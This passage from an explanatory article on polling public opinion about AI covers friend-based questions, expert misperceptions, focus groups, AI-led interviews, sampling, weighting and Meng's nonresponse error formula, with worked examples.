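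What people say about their friends can be more accurate than what they say about themselves, because it covers people who never answer polls. For example, if these people are 30% of voters, and 60% of them back a candidate whom only 45% of other voters back, the candidate's true support is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%, but a poll of people's own intentions gives 45%. If the people who never answer make up just 15% of respondents' friends, a poll about friends' intentions gives 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 45%, or about 47%, which removes half the error. Each report also covers several people, which reduces the sampling error, though by less than if friends did not resemble each other.

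Galesic, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave two further reasons in an article from the institute. People who are embarrassed to admit supporting an unpopular candidate find it easier to say that their friends do. And someone whose friends all plan to vote differently may switch to their choice before election day, so asking about friends can detect that change in advance.

A pollster could ask how many of a person's friends want stricter rules for AI, but the results might be less accurate than for questions about how friends will vote. Friends often talk about voting, but many have probably never discussed AI regulation. Respondents who do not know what their friends think may assume their friends agree with them, and their answers would then add little to an ordinary poll. Researchers can also check answers about voting against the election result, but for opinion on AI they would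 usually have only another poll to compare with.

### AI experts' impressions of the public

People who work on AI have friends and colleagues who are not typical of the public on this subject. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 experts who had been authors or presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 79% thought that people in the United States interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day. Only 27% of the public thought they interacted with it that often, and 43% thought they did so less than several times a week.

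Despite these figures, the experts may have been right about how often people interact with AI, which is what Pew asked them. Members of the public could report only the interactions they noticed, and some people, as Yam pointed out, use AI without knowing it. But the experts would misjudge how familiar the public is with AI if they assumed that people know how much they use it.

To measure how well experts know public opinion, a pollster would have to ask them to predict the public's answers. A rough substitute is to see how far off an expert would be who assumed that the public resembles other experts. There is some reason to expect this assumption. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, who found that lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites saw their own views reflected in public opinion. The surveys reported by McClain and colleagues allow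 the comparison on several points:

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used a chatbot | 98% | 33% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over 20 years | 62% | 33% |
| Are extremely or very concerned that AI will weaken connections between people | 37% | 57% |
| Are extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
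| Worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

An expert who assumed the public agreed with other experts would badly misjudge its views on chatbots and human connection, but would be almost exactly right about its views on bias, personal control and regulation. The accuracy of this assumption could also depend on where the expert works. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% at universities. The public's figure was 59%, so on this question a university expert's colleagues would be a better guide to public opinion than a company expert's colleagues. Pew did not weight the expert survey, and its results represent only the experts who replied.

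Wiblin told Yam in their 80,000 Hours interview that almost everyone he talks to about AI is an insider of some kind, and that insiders are "completely out of touch" with the public's feelings. He thought anyone who thinks about a subject all day may come to feel differently about it, so he did not consider them ignorant. Both said they were a little tired of hearing about AI, but Yam reported that 36% of the public thought people were making less of AI than they should, and another 36% thought the attention was about right.

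People outside the field can also misjudge each other, including on whether the public wants rules. *Misperceptions of Public Opinion During Crises* covers 82 weekly surveys of 36,667 people in Switzerland during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents regularly underestimated how popular masks, vaccination and a contact-tracing app were. People in the minority, who were usually strong opponents, made the largest errors, which is consistent with the false consensus effect. Regular news readers were more accurate, so the news can correct impressions as well as distort them.

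Limits on AI resemble the Swiss measures in that people would give something up to reduce a shared danger, and people might underestimate support for these limits in the same way. But people can't see a stranger's opinion of AI regulation the way the Swiss could see who was wearing a mask. Pollsters can measure any error by asking the same people whether they support a rule and what share of the public they think supports it.

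### Social media as a gauge

A person scrolling through posts about AI sees far more opinions than a street interviewer hears, but knows even less about whose they are. Zerback and Fawzi (2016, *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*) found experimentally that a fairly small number of online opinions considerably changed how much public support people thought there was for evicting violent immigrants. Two further experiments, reported in *'Vox Twitterati'*, found that Twitter posts quoted in news articles also changed readers' perceptions of public opinion, and through them the readers' own opinions.

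The choice of posts people see also distorts their impressions of public opinion. Zubrod and colleagues describe an experiment in which Luzsa and Mayr showed people news feeds that agreed with them. The participants overestimated public support for their views, especially when the posts had many likes, although people with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical of such signals. Bunker and Varnum found that heavier users of social media show a stronger false consensus effect, but the difference was smaller than laypeople expected. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who already think that everyone agrees with them enjoy social media more.

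Collecting every post, instead of only those that one feed shows, would remove the feed's distortion, but it would still count posts and not people. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 10 are enthusiastic about AI and each post about it 20 times a month, 50 are worried and each post once a month, and 40 never post. The enthusiasts write 200 of the 250 posts, so software that sorted every post correctly would classify 80% of them as enthusiastic, although only 10% of the group is. If the worried people each posted 20 times a month and the enthusiasts once, the same software would classify 99% of the posts as worried.

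Weighting can't easily correct this, because analysts often don't know a poster's age, education or even country, and people who never post have no posts to weight. A pollster can measure the error by asking a probability sample what they think of AI and how often they post about it. Counts of posts may be a reasonable guide to opinion if frequent posters answer much as everyone else does, and if not, the pollster can see in which direction the counts mislead.

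## Planned interviews and focus groups, led by people or by AI

Street interviewers and readers of social media hear from whoever stops or posts. Researchers who want people's own words can instead plan whom to talk to, what to ask and how to interpret the replies. Social scientists call this qualitative research, and its planning, rather than the number of people, separates it from anecdote. For *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, Smoła, Młoźniak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 50 Poles, half as many people as the New York canvasser questioned. But they sought participants of varied social backgrounds and analysed the replies systematically.

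### Rules for choosing, asking and interpreting

Qualitative researchers usually choose participants for variety. For *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, researchers held separate discussions with healthcare professionals, members of the public, sixth-form students and retired people. A small random sample of people in Wales might have included no healthcare professionals, so giving them their own group made the researchers more likely to hear views held only in that profession.

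Interviewers then work from a topic guide, a list of subjects and main questions to cover with everyone. They can follow up on what each person says, but they are not supposed to argue with one person and only listen to the next, as the cyclist did. *AI in Neurological Health Care* based its guide partly on earlier studies, tested it with a patient with Parkinson's disease and revised it before using it.

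Afterwards, researchers transcribe the recordings and code them, which means attaching labels or scores to passages according to written rules. Often two people code the same passages separately to see whether they agree. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders scored 395 answers from interviews with university students on a scale from 1 (very vague) to 5 (very specific). They gave the same score 53% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time.

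High agreement between coders can mean little if nearly all the answers are alike. Suppose two coders sort 100 interviews into "worried about AI" and "not worried", and each puts 90 in the first pile. If they sorted at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of interviews. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieve. If they agree on 94 interviews, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. If each had put 50 interviews in each pile, chance agreement would be 50%, and agreeing on 94 would give a kappa of 0.88.

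Guven and colleagues had this problem when their coders also scored how relevant each answer was. The coders agreed exactly on 93% of answers, but almost every answer got a 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also allows for how far apart two scores are, was only 0.37. For specificity it was 0.65, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. The same problem arises when a study finds that almost everybody is worried about AI, because two coders could agree on nearly every interview but disagree about many of the few people who weren't worried. Even a high alpha shows only that the coders applied the rules alike, and both may have misunderstood a respondent in the same way.

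Researchers often stop when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. The Welsh researchers concluded that they had reached it because no new themes came up in the last focus group. One such group is weak evidence, because if 10% of people hold some view, a group of eight people chosen at random has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of including nobody who holds it. Several groups in a row with nothing new would be more convincing.

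These rules remove some of the weaknesses of street interviews. Other people can check a recording, and a second coder can notice when an interviewer interprets too many answers as worry. But the results still don't show what percentage of the population holds a view. If three of the four Welsh groups had raised a concern, that would not mean 75% of Welsh people share it, because the researchers chose to give students and healthcare professionals a group each.

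### How 48 interviews changed a questionnaire

Before running a poll, pollsters use a small number of interviews to improve the questions. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer finds out how someone understands a draft question and reaches an answer. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 of these interviews, which Gallup conducted in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. Gallup was preparing questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Its partner on the AI questions is Microsoft, which sells AI products.

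| What the interviewers found | What Gallup did |
|---|---|
| People took "AI" to mean chatbots, and often left out search tools and smart home devices | Gave everyone a shared definition |
| A definition about computers doing "things that usually require human thinking" confused people | Listed common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country |
| "Daily" users included people who used AI once a day and people who used it many times, with very different feelings about it | Added categories for more frequent use |
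| People resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried" | Asked separate yes/no questions about several feelings |
| Many people who had never used AI gave reasoned opinions | Found it possible to ask non-users for their attitudes, but planned to monitor how well they understood |

Gallup also decided to ask first whether people had heard of AI, and to skip the later questions for those who had not.

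The question about hope and worry drew more thoughtful replies than the other general questions, even though its answer options did not work. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A British participant was not very worried personally, but feared for the jobs of people early in their careers. A South African man proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee, but was uneasy about job losses in his country and feared that AI would kill people because it knows their weaknesses. The new questions let all three report both good and bad feelings, though someone who says yes to both "happy" and "worried" no longer has to say which is stronger.

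The new definition also has a drawback. It directs attention to tools that write, draw and answer questions, so people's opinions may not cover facial recognition or software that screens job applicants. Gallup accepted a narrower subject to be more confident that people in different countries were judging the same thing.

Gallup rewrote its questions before the poll began, whereas the New York canvasser made a similar discovery about the word "controls" in the middle of a survey. Forty-eight interviews are enough to reveal most common misunderstandings. If 10% of people misread a question, the chance that at least one of 48 randomly chosen people will misread it is over 99%. But if Gallup divided the interviews equally, there were only 12 in each country. If 10% of people in just one of those countries misread a question, the chance of catching the problem is about 72%. Gallup held none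 of these interviews in more than 130 of the countries it polled.

### What a group adds and distorts

In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a small number of people. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) used focus groups to hear how people explained opinions that a survey could count. Stone's organisation, Diffusion, held five focus groups across the UK and surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025. In the survey, 68% expected AI to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations most, 10% expected it to benefit working people and the middle class most, and 22% were unsure.

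According to Stone, the same belief came up unprompted in all five groups. A parent in the East Midlands thought companies would make ordinary people dependent on AI, then stop paying salaries. A retired man in the West Midlands spoke of the 1% controlling the 99%. These remarks show how people think the rich will gain, which the 68% figure can't. But a third participant, who said "Not us. Just the billionaires", was answering a question about who would benefit, so at least one example was prompted. Philanthropic donors paid for the research and, Stone says, had no influence on it. Stone wrote the report to advise politicians on how to win support for AI policies, and a belief shared by every group is particularly useful for that.

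People in a group can build on each other's ideas. *Perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in Japan* used groups instead of single interviews so that healthcare workers could hear and respond to one another. But a participant who repeats an idea may have picked it up from someone else in the group. For this reason, *How does qualitative data collection modality affect disclosure of sensitive information* counted only the first sensitive disclosure in each group. By the same logic, Stone's groups provide five independent observations that the belief comes up, not one for each person who voiced it.

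Each person in a focus group also has less time to talk. The neurology researchers held two discussions of about two hours, with seven and eight people, which left at most 15 to 17 minutes per person. *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test* compared three ways of finding out what would make people more or less likely to use such a test. Interviewees contributed an average of 1.9 different points each, focus group members 0.9 and people who filled in a questionnaire 0.7. In total, the interviews produced 29 points, the focus groups 30 and the questionnaires 21. The interviews and focus groups each missed some points that the other uncovered.

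Researchers disagree about whether people are franker in groups. *Exploring the nature of stigmatising beliefs about depression and help-seeking* used groups partly because they may encourage people to discuss sensitive subjects, while *Cancer patients’ experiences with immune checkpoint modulators* warns that the lack of privacy may deter them. People may hold back when the subject is AI at work. Anthropic (2025) had its chatbot, Claude, interview 1,000 people from a range of occupations, and 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker recalled saying nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and might well say nothing in a focus group too.

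A moderator's question can also make a group sound more united than it is. For Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026), 15 politically independent Americans, none older than 42, answered five open-ended questions in an online video focus group. When asked whether politicians, regulators and technology executives were making decisions about AI with "Main Street" in mind, they almost unanimously said no. The organisation found the similarity of their language striking, but some of it may have come from the question, since at least one participant repeated the phrase "Main Street". The agreement also suited the organisation, which presents independents as sharing a distrust of both parties and big technology companies. It does state that the study was not designed for statistical generalisation.

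### Letting an AI ask the questions

A skilled interviewer can talk to only a few people a day. In an AI-led interview, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) asks the questions and follows up on the replies, so thousands of people can take part at once. To illustrate what researchers hope to gain, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes three imaginary people who give the same answer to a closed question about restricting immigration. One has struggled to find a flat, one likes immigrant colleagues but distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration, and one has absorbed the view from family without thinking much about it. A poll would record them as identical. Wuttke and colleagues then used AI to interview 571 people in Germany and found markedly different ways of thinking about migration among groups with similar attitudes.

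The few comparisons with human interviewers are encouraging but limited. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat about asking for help with their studies, with either an AI or one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers. The two kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from students. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could not rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on the five-point scale. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. On the first day the AI repeated itself and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

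The human interviewers had to type their questions, which made the comparison fair but removed the advantages of speech and facial expression. *AInterviewer* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, attributes the AI's larger volume of text to how much faster it could formulate questions, and warns that the results do not show that AI can replace expert interviewers. Wuttke and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that AI interviewers do about as well as students, but that experts collect richer material. Social Science Space's *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale* (2024) describes a more favourable result, in which sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics read transcripts of AI-led interviews and rated them about equal to what an average human expert would achieve. However, the students compared the transcripts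 with their own idea of an average expert, not with comparable interviews by one.

A good result for one AI system may not hold for another, even a newer one. Shortly before their study, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from OpenAI's GPT-4o to GPT-5. With the same instructions, the new model lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they went back to the old one. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI interviewers on three topics, using 450 human participants. It measured faults such as leading and unclear questions, and found that tests on simulated participants predicted the results with real people well, with an average correlation of 0.86. Two of the researchers work for Listen Labs, which sells AI-led interviews. The comparison did not include human interviewers.

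### What 500 people had in mind

Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, used an AI interviewer to investigate why a 2025 Ipsos poll had seemed more favourable to AI than a Pew one. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. The AI then asked what they had pictured when answering. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others of fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic.

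A larger division was between people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving them time, and the 36% who had also considered its effects on society, such as on jobs or privacy.

| What people considered | Share of respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

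The topline is the average of the two groups, weighted by size. For agreement, this is 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31, or about 51%, which matches the reported 50% if the published figures are rounded. For disagreement, it is 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 39, or about 20%. Neither group's agreement was near 50%. The groups contained roughly 320 and 180 people, so if this had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 31-point difference in agreement would be about 9 points. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference.

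Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about determined their answers, and expects AI to become less popular as more people consider its effects on society. If that is right, and the share who do so rises from 36% to 60%, agreement should fall to 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 31%, or about 43%. But the interviewer asked what people had been thinking about only after they had answered. Someone who disliked AI for another reason could have disagreed first and then mentioned job losses as a justification. A third factor, such as rarely using AI, could also make people both more critical and more likely to talk about society. In either case, getting more people to think about society might not change overall agreement.

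*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to both explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different combinations of closed questions and AI-led interviews about immigration and tariffs. People who discussed immigration with the AI before answering were 0.35 points more favourable, on a seven-point scale, to letting undocumented immigrants stay. There was no such effect for tariffs. What people have just been thinking about can therefore change their answers, but does not always do so.

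The order also affected the reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they answered the closed question first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. Austin and colleagues point out that people often defend an opinion they have already stated instead of reconsidering the subject. An interview held after the closed question may therefore misrepresent why people answered as they did.

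An AI interview can also change people's later answers. When Austin and colleagues repeated the closed questions later in the survey, people whom the AI had interviewed after their first answer were 13 percentage points more likely to change it on immigration, and 8 points more likely on tariffs, than people who had only answered closed questions. On average, those interviewed moved very slightly towards the extremes. Asking people to write down why they held their position may have had a similar, smaller effect, so the change may not all be due to the AI.

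Second Raven could test how much people's way of thinking affects their answers about AI by randomly assigning half of a new sample to consider society before answering, and the other half to consider their own lives. If the two groups' rates of agreement differed by close to 31 points, Second Raven's explanation would be largely right.

### Large studies and their sponsors

In April 2026, the polling company YouGov had its AI interviewer ask 1,184 members of its US panel up to 12 questions each. An AI sorted the conversations into 13 themes. Everyday use came up in 63% of interviews, corporate responsibility in 32%, work and the economy in 29%, long-term existential risk in 20% and the environment in 12%. YouGov was demonstrating technology it sells. It states that participants chose to take part and don't represent the country, but its commentary still describes the results as percentages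 of "Americans" and "U.S. adults".

The opening prompt invited people to imagine speaking to the leaders of the biggest AI companies and suggested that they think about their experiences using AI. This probably helped make corporate responsibility and everyday use common themes. People may also care about themes they don't mention. Only 20% of YouGov's interviewees brought up existential risk in their short conversations, but when Quinnipiac's pollsters asked about it directly a month earlier, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

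For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers to open-ended questions in March and April 2026. Slingshot, a polling firm, calls this a "focus poll" and promotes it as combining the depth of a focus group with the statistical strength of a poll. But unlike people in a focus group, participants couldn't build on or challenge each other's answers. The method also leaves out people who can't or won't record themselves.

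Slingshot emphasises that people raised issues without being led. That is probably true of its broad opening question. Slingshot classed the replies of the largest group, 33%, as "concerned but mixed". Other questions gave people a good deal of information first. People leaned against using AI in war generally, but more supported than opposed its use when Slingshot described AI processing targeting data in Iran. Their reasons help explain this, because supporters distinguished between AI that analyses information and AI that makes decisions. However, they were responding to one example that Slingshot had chosen.

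The largest of these studies is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude also classified the interviews. The most common concern was unreliability, which 27% raised; 22% raised jobs and the economy, and 7% raised existential risk. Overall, 67% viewed AI positively.

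The study left out everyone who didn't use Claude, and probably many who had tried it and given up, so the margin of error for a random sample of this size, about a third of a percentage point, doesn't apply. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who found AI valuable, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. The interviewees were also giving their views on AI to an AI made by Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in favourable answers.

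Anthropic (2026), a survey of the general public, gives a rough check on the interviews. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans which of 20 possible harms worried them, and weighted the results. Job loss worried 64%, while only about 25% of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy. The interviews left out people who don't use AI, but that explains only part of the gap, since 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day were also worried about job loss. Most of the difference probably arose because the survey showed people a list of harms, while the interviewer asked people to think of their own.

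Using AI to analyse so many interviews can also introduce errors. Austin and colleagues had a language model summarise why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay, and estimate how common each reason was. It identified the reasons well but estimated their frequency badly. In one run it rated family and humanitarian concerns as "high", though only 13.5% of people had mentioned them, and the lack of a criminal record as "medium", though 48.6% had. It did much better when the researchers gave it a list of reasons and had it label each comment separately. They checked 300 labels and found 4 clearly wrong and 16 doubtful. An AI's summary that "many" people said something is therefore much weaker evidence than a count of labelled interviews.

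AI interviewers pose a further problem for studies of opinion on AI, because people who dislike AI may refuse to talk to them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists antipathy towards AI among the open questions. Only 10 of the 2,253 people who started Austin and colleagues' survey dropped out, all before the part with the AI, but the participants were paid members of an online research platform.

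Suppose 600 of 1,000 people are worried about AI, and 10% of them agree to an AI-led interview, as do 20% of the other 400. The AI will interview 60 worried people and 80 others, so only 43% of the interviewees will be worried, even if the AI conducts every interview perfectly. Weighting by age and education would not correct this if worried people refused more often within every age and education group. Researchers could measure the problem by first asking everyone a few closed questions, then randomly offering half of them a human interviewer and the other half an AI. They could then compare the earlier answers of the people who accept each offer.

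## Who answers online and telephone polls

People turn down ordinary pollsters as well as AI interviewers. Pew Research Center invited 5,854 members of a standing panel to take the survey for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 5,119 (87%) did. But many more people had refused to join the panel or had since dropped out, and counting them lowers the response rate to 3%. How well such a poll represents the other 97% depends largely on how the pollsters found their respondents and adjusted the results.

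### Three ways to find respondents

Random dialling lets Quinnipiac's pollsters reach people with unlisted numbers, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. Interviewers call between 5 and 9 p.m. on weekdays, with additional hours at weekends, usually over four to seven days. If nobody answers, they try the number at least three times. Quinnipiac says random dialling gives everyone an equal chance of selection. This is only roughly true, because someone with a landline and a mobile has two chances and someone without a telephone has none.

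About once a year, Pew Research Center mails a letter and a small advance payment to a random sample of households from a US Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew asks the adult in each household who has the next birthday to take part, because otherwise the person who most enjoys surveys would probably volunteer. People who agree join its survey panel, and Pew invites a sample of them to each survey. Most answer online, but Pew also offers the telephone because some groups are reluctant to use the web. In a May and June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 9,464 people answered online and 286 by telephone.

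Gallup's panel and KnowledgePanel, owned by the research company Ipsos, work in much the same way. NORC, a research organisation that polls with the Associated Press, does more to recruit its panel. It contacts randomly selected households by post, e-mail and telephone, and also sends interviewers to people's homes, according to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026).

Opt-in panels recruit their members through advertisements and social media posts. This is much cheaper than writing to random addresses, and the pollster still has some control over who ends up in the sample. The pollster can set quotas, for example by accepting no more women over 65 once there are enough. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) describes another method, matching, as used in the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey of 60,000 people. Its researchers draw a person at random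 from census data, then search the polling company YouGov's pool of respondents for someone as similar as possible in characteristics such as gender and race. The matched sample closely resembles the country on those characteristics, but it still consists entirely of people who take online surveys.

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's vice president of methods, says that opt-in polls may give results similar to those of random samples when they measure what all adults think about a single topic. They do worse on young adults and on rare behaviour. Kennedy also warns that random selection doesn't guarantee a good poll, and says that some recent election polls with random samples were far off because the pollsters weighted them badly.

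Few academic surveys about AI have used random samples. Dreksler and colleagues report that, of 112 surveys from 2014 to 2023 classified by sampling method in AI SHARE, a database of survey questions about AI, 18% used probability samples. Another 39% used quotas or weighting to make their samples more representative, and 43% used online samples with neither. Academic work makes up 92% of the database's public opinion surveys, so these figures are more relevant to claims in journal articles that "the public" trusts or distrusts some use of AI. They don't describe the national polls that newspapers usually report.

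One survey can also combine several methods. For a survey about AI in many countries, Ipsos (2025) questioned about 1,036 Americans from its KnowledgePanel. In countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria, it used other online panels and river sampling, which means inviting people while they browse websites. If Indians in such a survey seem keener on AI than Americans, this may be partly because the Indian sample left out people who are rarely online.

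### What weighting can and can't repair

Pollsters weight every kind of sample. Quinnipiac weights its samples to match census figures for gender, age, education, race and region. In a May 2026 poll on AI, CBS News and YouGov also weighted by people's votes in the 2024 presidential election.

Such adjustments can't correct the result if, within each group, worried people are more willing to answer. In the invented country from the first section, non-graduates are 60% of the population. Among them, 60% worry about AI, compared with 40% of graduates, so 52% of the whole population is worried. Suppose that worried people are one and a half times as likely as others to answer a poll about AI, whatever their education. Then 69.2% of the non-graduates who answer will be worried, and 50% of the graduates. Weighting by education gives 0.6 × 69.2% + 0.4 × 50% = 61.5%, which is more than nine points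 too high, even though the weighted sample has the right share of graduates.

To fix this, the pollster would have to weight by a trait that correlates with worry about AI and whose frequency in the population is known. Past votes help only as far as opinion on AI follows party lines. How often people use computers might work better, if a reliable national figure exists.

Weighting also makes a poll less precise, because the result depends heavily on the few people with large weights. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults from a random panel, had a design effect of 1.68. This means it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people (1,330 divided by 1.68). Its margin of error is therefore about 3.5 points, instead of the 2.7 it would have been without the design effect.

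### Why a 3% response rate matters

A low response rate doesn't bias a poll if the people who answer have the same views as those who don't. But when few people answer, even a small difference in willingness to respond can distort the result. Suppose a pollster invites 100,000 people, half of whom are worried about AI, and 3.3% of the worried people and 2.7% of the others respond. The sample will contain 1,650 worried people and 1,350 others, so the poll will show that 55% are worried instead of 50%. If the response rates were 60.3% and 59.7%, the gap would still be 0.6 percentage points, but the poll would show 50.3%.

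The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski have argued that pollsters should account for not knowing what nonrespondents think. Chooi notes that their method gives an error of about 49 points for a poll with a stated error of about 3. If 3% of the people invited respond, and half of them are worried, the worried respondents make up 1.5% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 1.5%, if no nonrespondents are worried, to 98.5%, if all of them are, which is a range of 48.5 points either side of 50%.

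Nobody thinks that opinion on AI is that uncertain. It could be near either limit only if the people who answer were almost completely unlike everyone else. Election polls with similarly low response rates are usually wrong by a few points, not 49. But Dominitz and Manski's calculation shows that people's confidence in a poll rests mostly on an assumption about those who didn't answer, and only a little on the number who did.

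The error may also change from one survey to the next. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared German surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official records. Most surveys from the first months of the campaign underestimated the vaccination rate, but most later ones overestimated it. If the mix of people willing to answer polls about AI shifted in a similar way when the subject became more political, part of a reported trend in opinion could come from the change in who responded.

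### A formula for the error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much such differences matter. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the error in an unweighted result is

sample share − true share = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, so 10,000 out of 260 million adults gives f = 0.000038. The last term, σ, measures how divided the population is. If a share p of people hold a view, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and holding the view. It is positive if people who hold the view are more likely to take part, and negative if they are less likely.

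The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Each person in the population has two numbers, one that is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if not, and another that is 1 if they hold the view and 0 if not. The error in the sample share equals the covariance of these two numbers divided by f. The covariance is ρ multiplied by both standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ, and dividing by f turns the first into √((1 − f)/f). No step requires random selection, so the formula holds for any sample, as Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*.

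Random selection keeps ρ extremely small. In a population of 260 million, its typical size would be about 0.00006. Suppose instead that an opt-in poll has 10,000 respondents, opinion is evenly split and ρ is 0.001, which most researchers would consider negligible in any other context. The error is then 0.001 × 161 × 0.5, or about 8 percentage points, while the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1 point. Meng also shows how many randomly chosen people would give an equally large typical error:

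effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = 0.0000385/0.000001 ≈ 38

So the 10,000 respondents give about as accurate an estimate as 38 randomly chosen people would. A correlation (ρ) of 0.001 means that the sample contains about 5,800 people who hold the view and 4,200 who don't, because those who hold it were 38% more likely to take part. That difference is considerable, but pollsters could easily miss it.

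### The same formula on the road

The formula also applies to a traveller's conversations. Suppose a traveller talks with 100 people, and worried people are again 38% more likely to end up in a conversation, perhaps because they are keener to talk about AI. With 100 people out of 260 million, ρ is about 0.0001, ten times smaller than in the poll. But √((1 − f)/f) is ten times larger, so the two changes cancel and the traveller's impression will also be about 8 points too high on average.

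Chance adds a further error, which is larger for the traveller. The next table gives the typical error, including chance, when half the population is worried.

| People heard | Typical error if they are a random sample | Typical error if worried people are 38% more likely to take part | Random sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 18 points | 8 people |
| 100 | 5 points | 9 points | 28 people |
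| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 8.2 points | 37 people |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 8.1 points | 38 people |

If both samples are equally lopsided, a poll of 10,000 people is hardly better than 100 conversations. A poll's advantage is that pollsters can make the sample less lopsided by inviting people at random and weighting the results, which a traveller mostly can't do. Meng cautions that weighting seldom makes a self-selected sample as good as a random one, because nobody knows how likely each person was to take part.

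Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, but they can after an election, because the result shows how the whole population of voters chose. In the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in the Cooperative Election Study and voting for Donald Trump. Meng guessed that all the pollsters together might have collected as many as 2.3 million responses late in the campaign. With a correlation of that size, even that many responses would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 400 random responses.

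Chooi repeated the analysis for 2024. In Texas, 4,222 people took part in the study, but their responses estimated Trump's share of the vote only about as accurately as a random sample of 19 Texans would have. In Wyoming, the responses of 88 people were as accurate as a random sample of 17. These figures come from the sample before weighting and include people who did not vote, which accounts for some of the error. But when Chooi counted only people with a record of voting, the typical error across the states fell only from 13 points to 12.

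Larger samples have misled researchers outside elections too. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official figures. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was wrong by 37 points on average, while the smaller one, with 2,700, was wrong by 14.

Chooi could reduce the typical error for 2024 from 13 points to 5 by assuming that Trump's voters would be as unwilling to respond as they had been in 2016. Pollsters who ask about AI can't do the same, because they have no election result to check against. They also can't calculate ρ from a poll alone, because it includes only people who responded. The best they can do is include a few questions whose true answers they know from other records, and see how far off the poll's results are.

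### Different answers by telephone and on the web

Meng's formula covers only errors caused by who takes part. It assumes that people's recorded answers match what they think, but answers can depend on whether people are talking to an interviewer or clicking on a screen.

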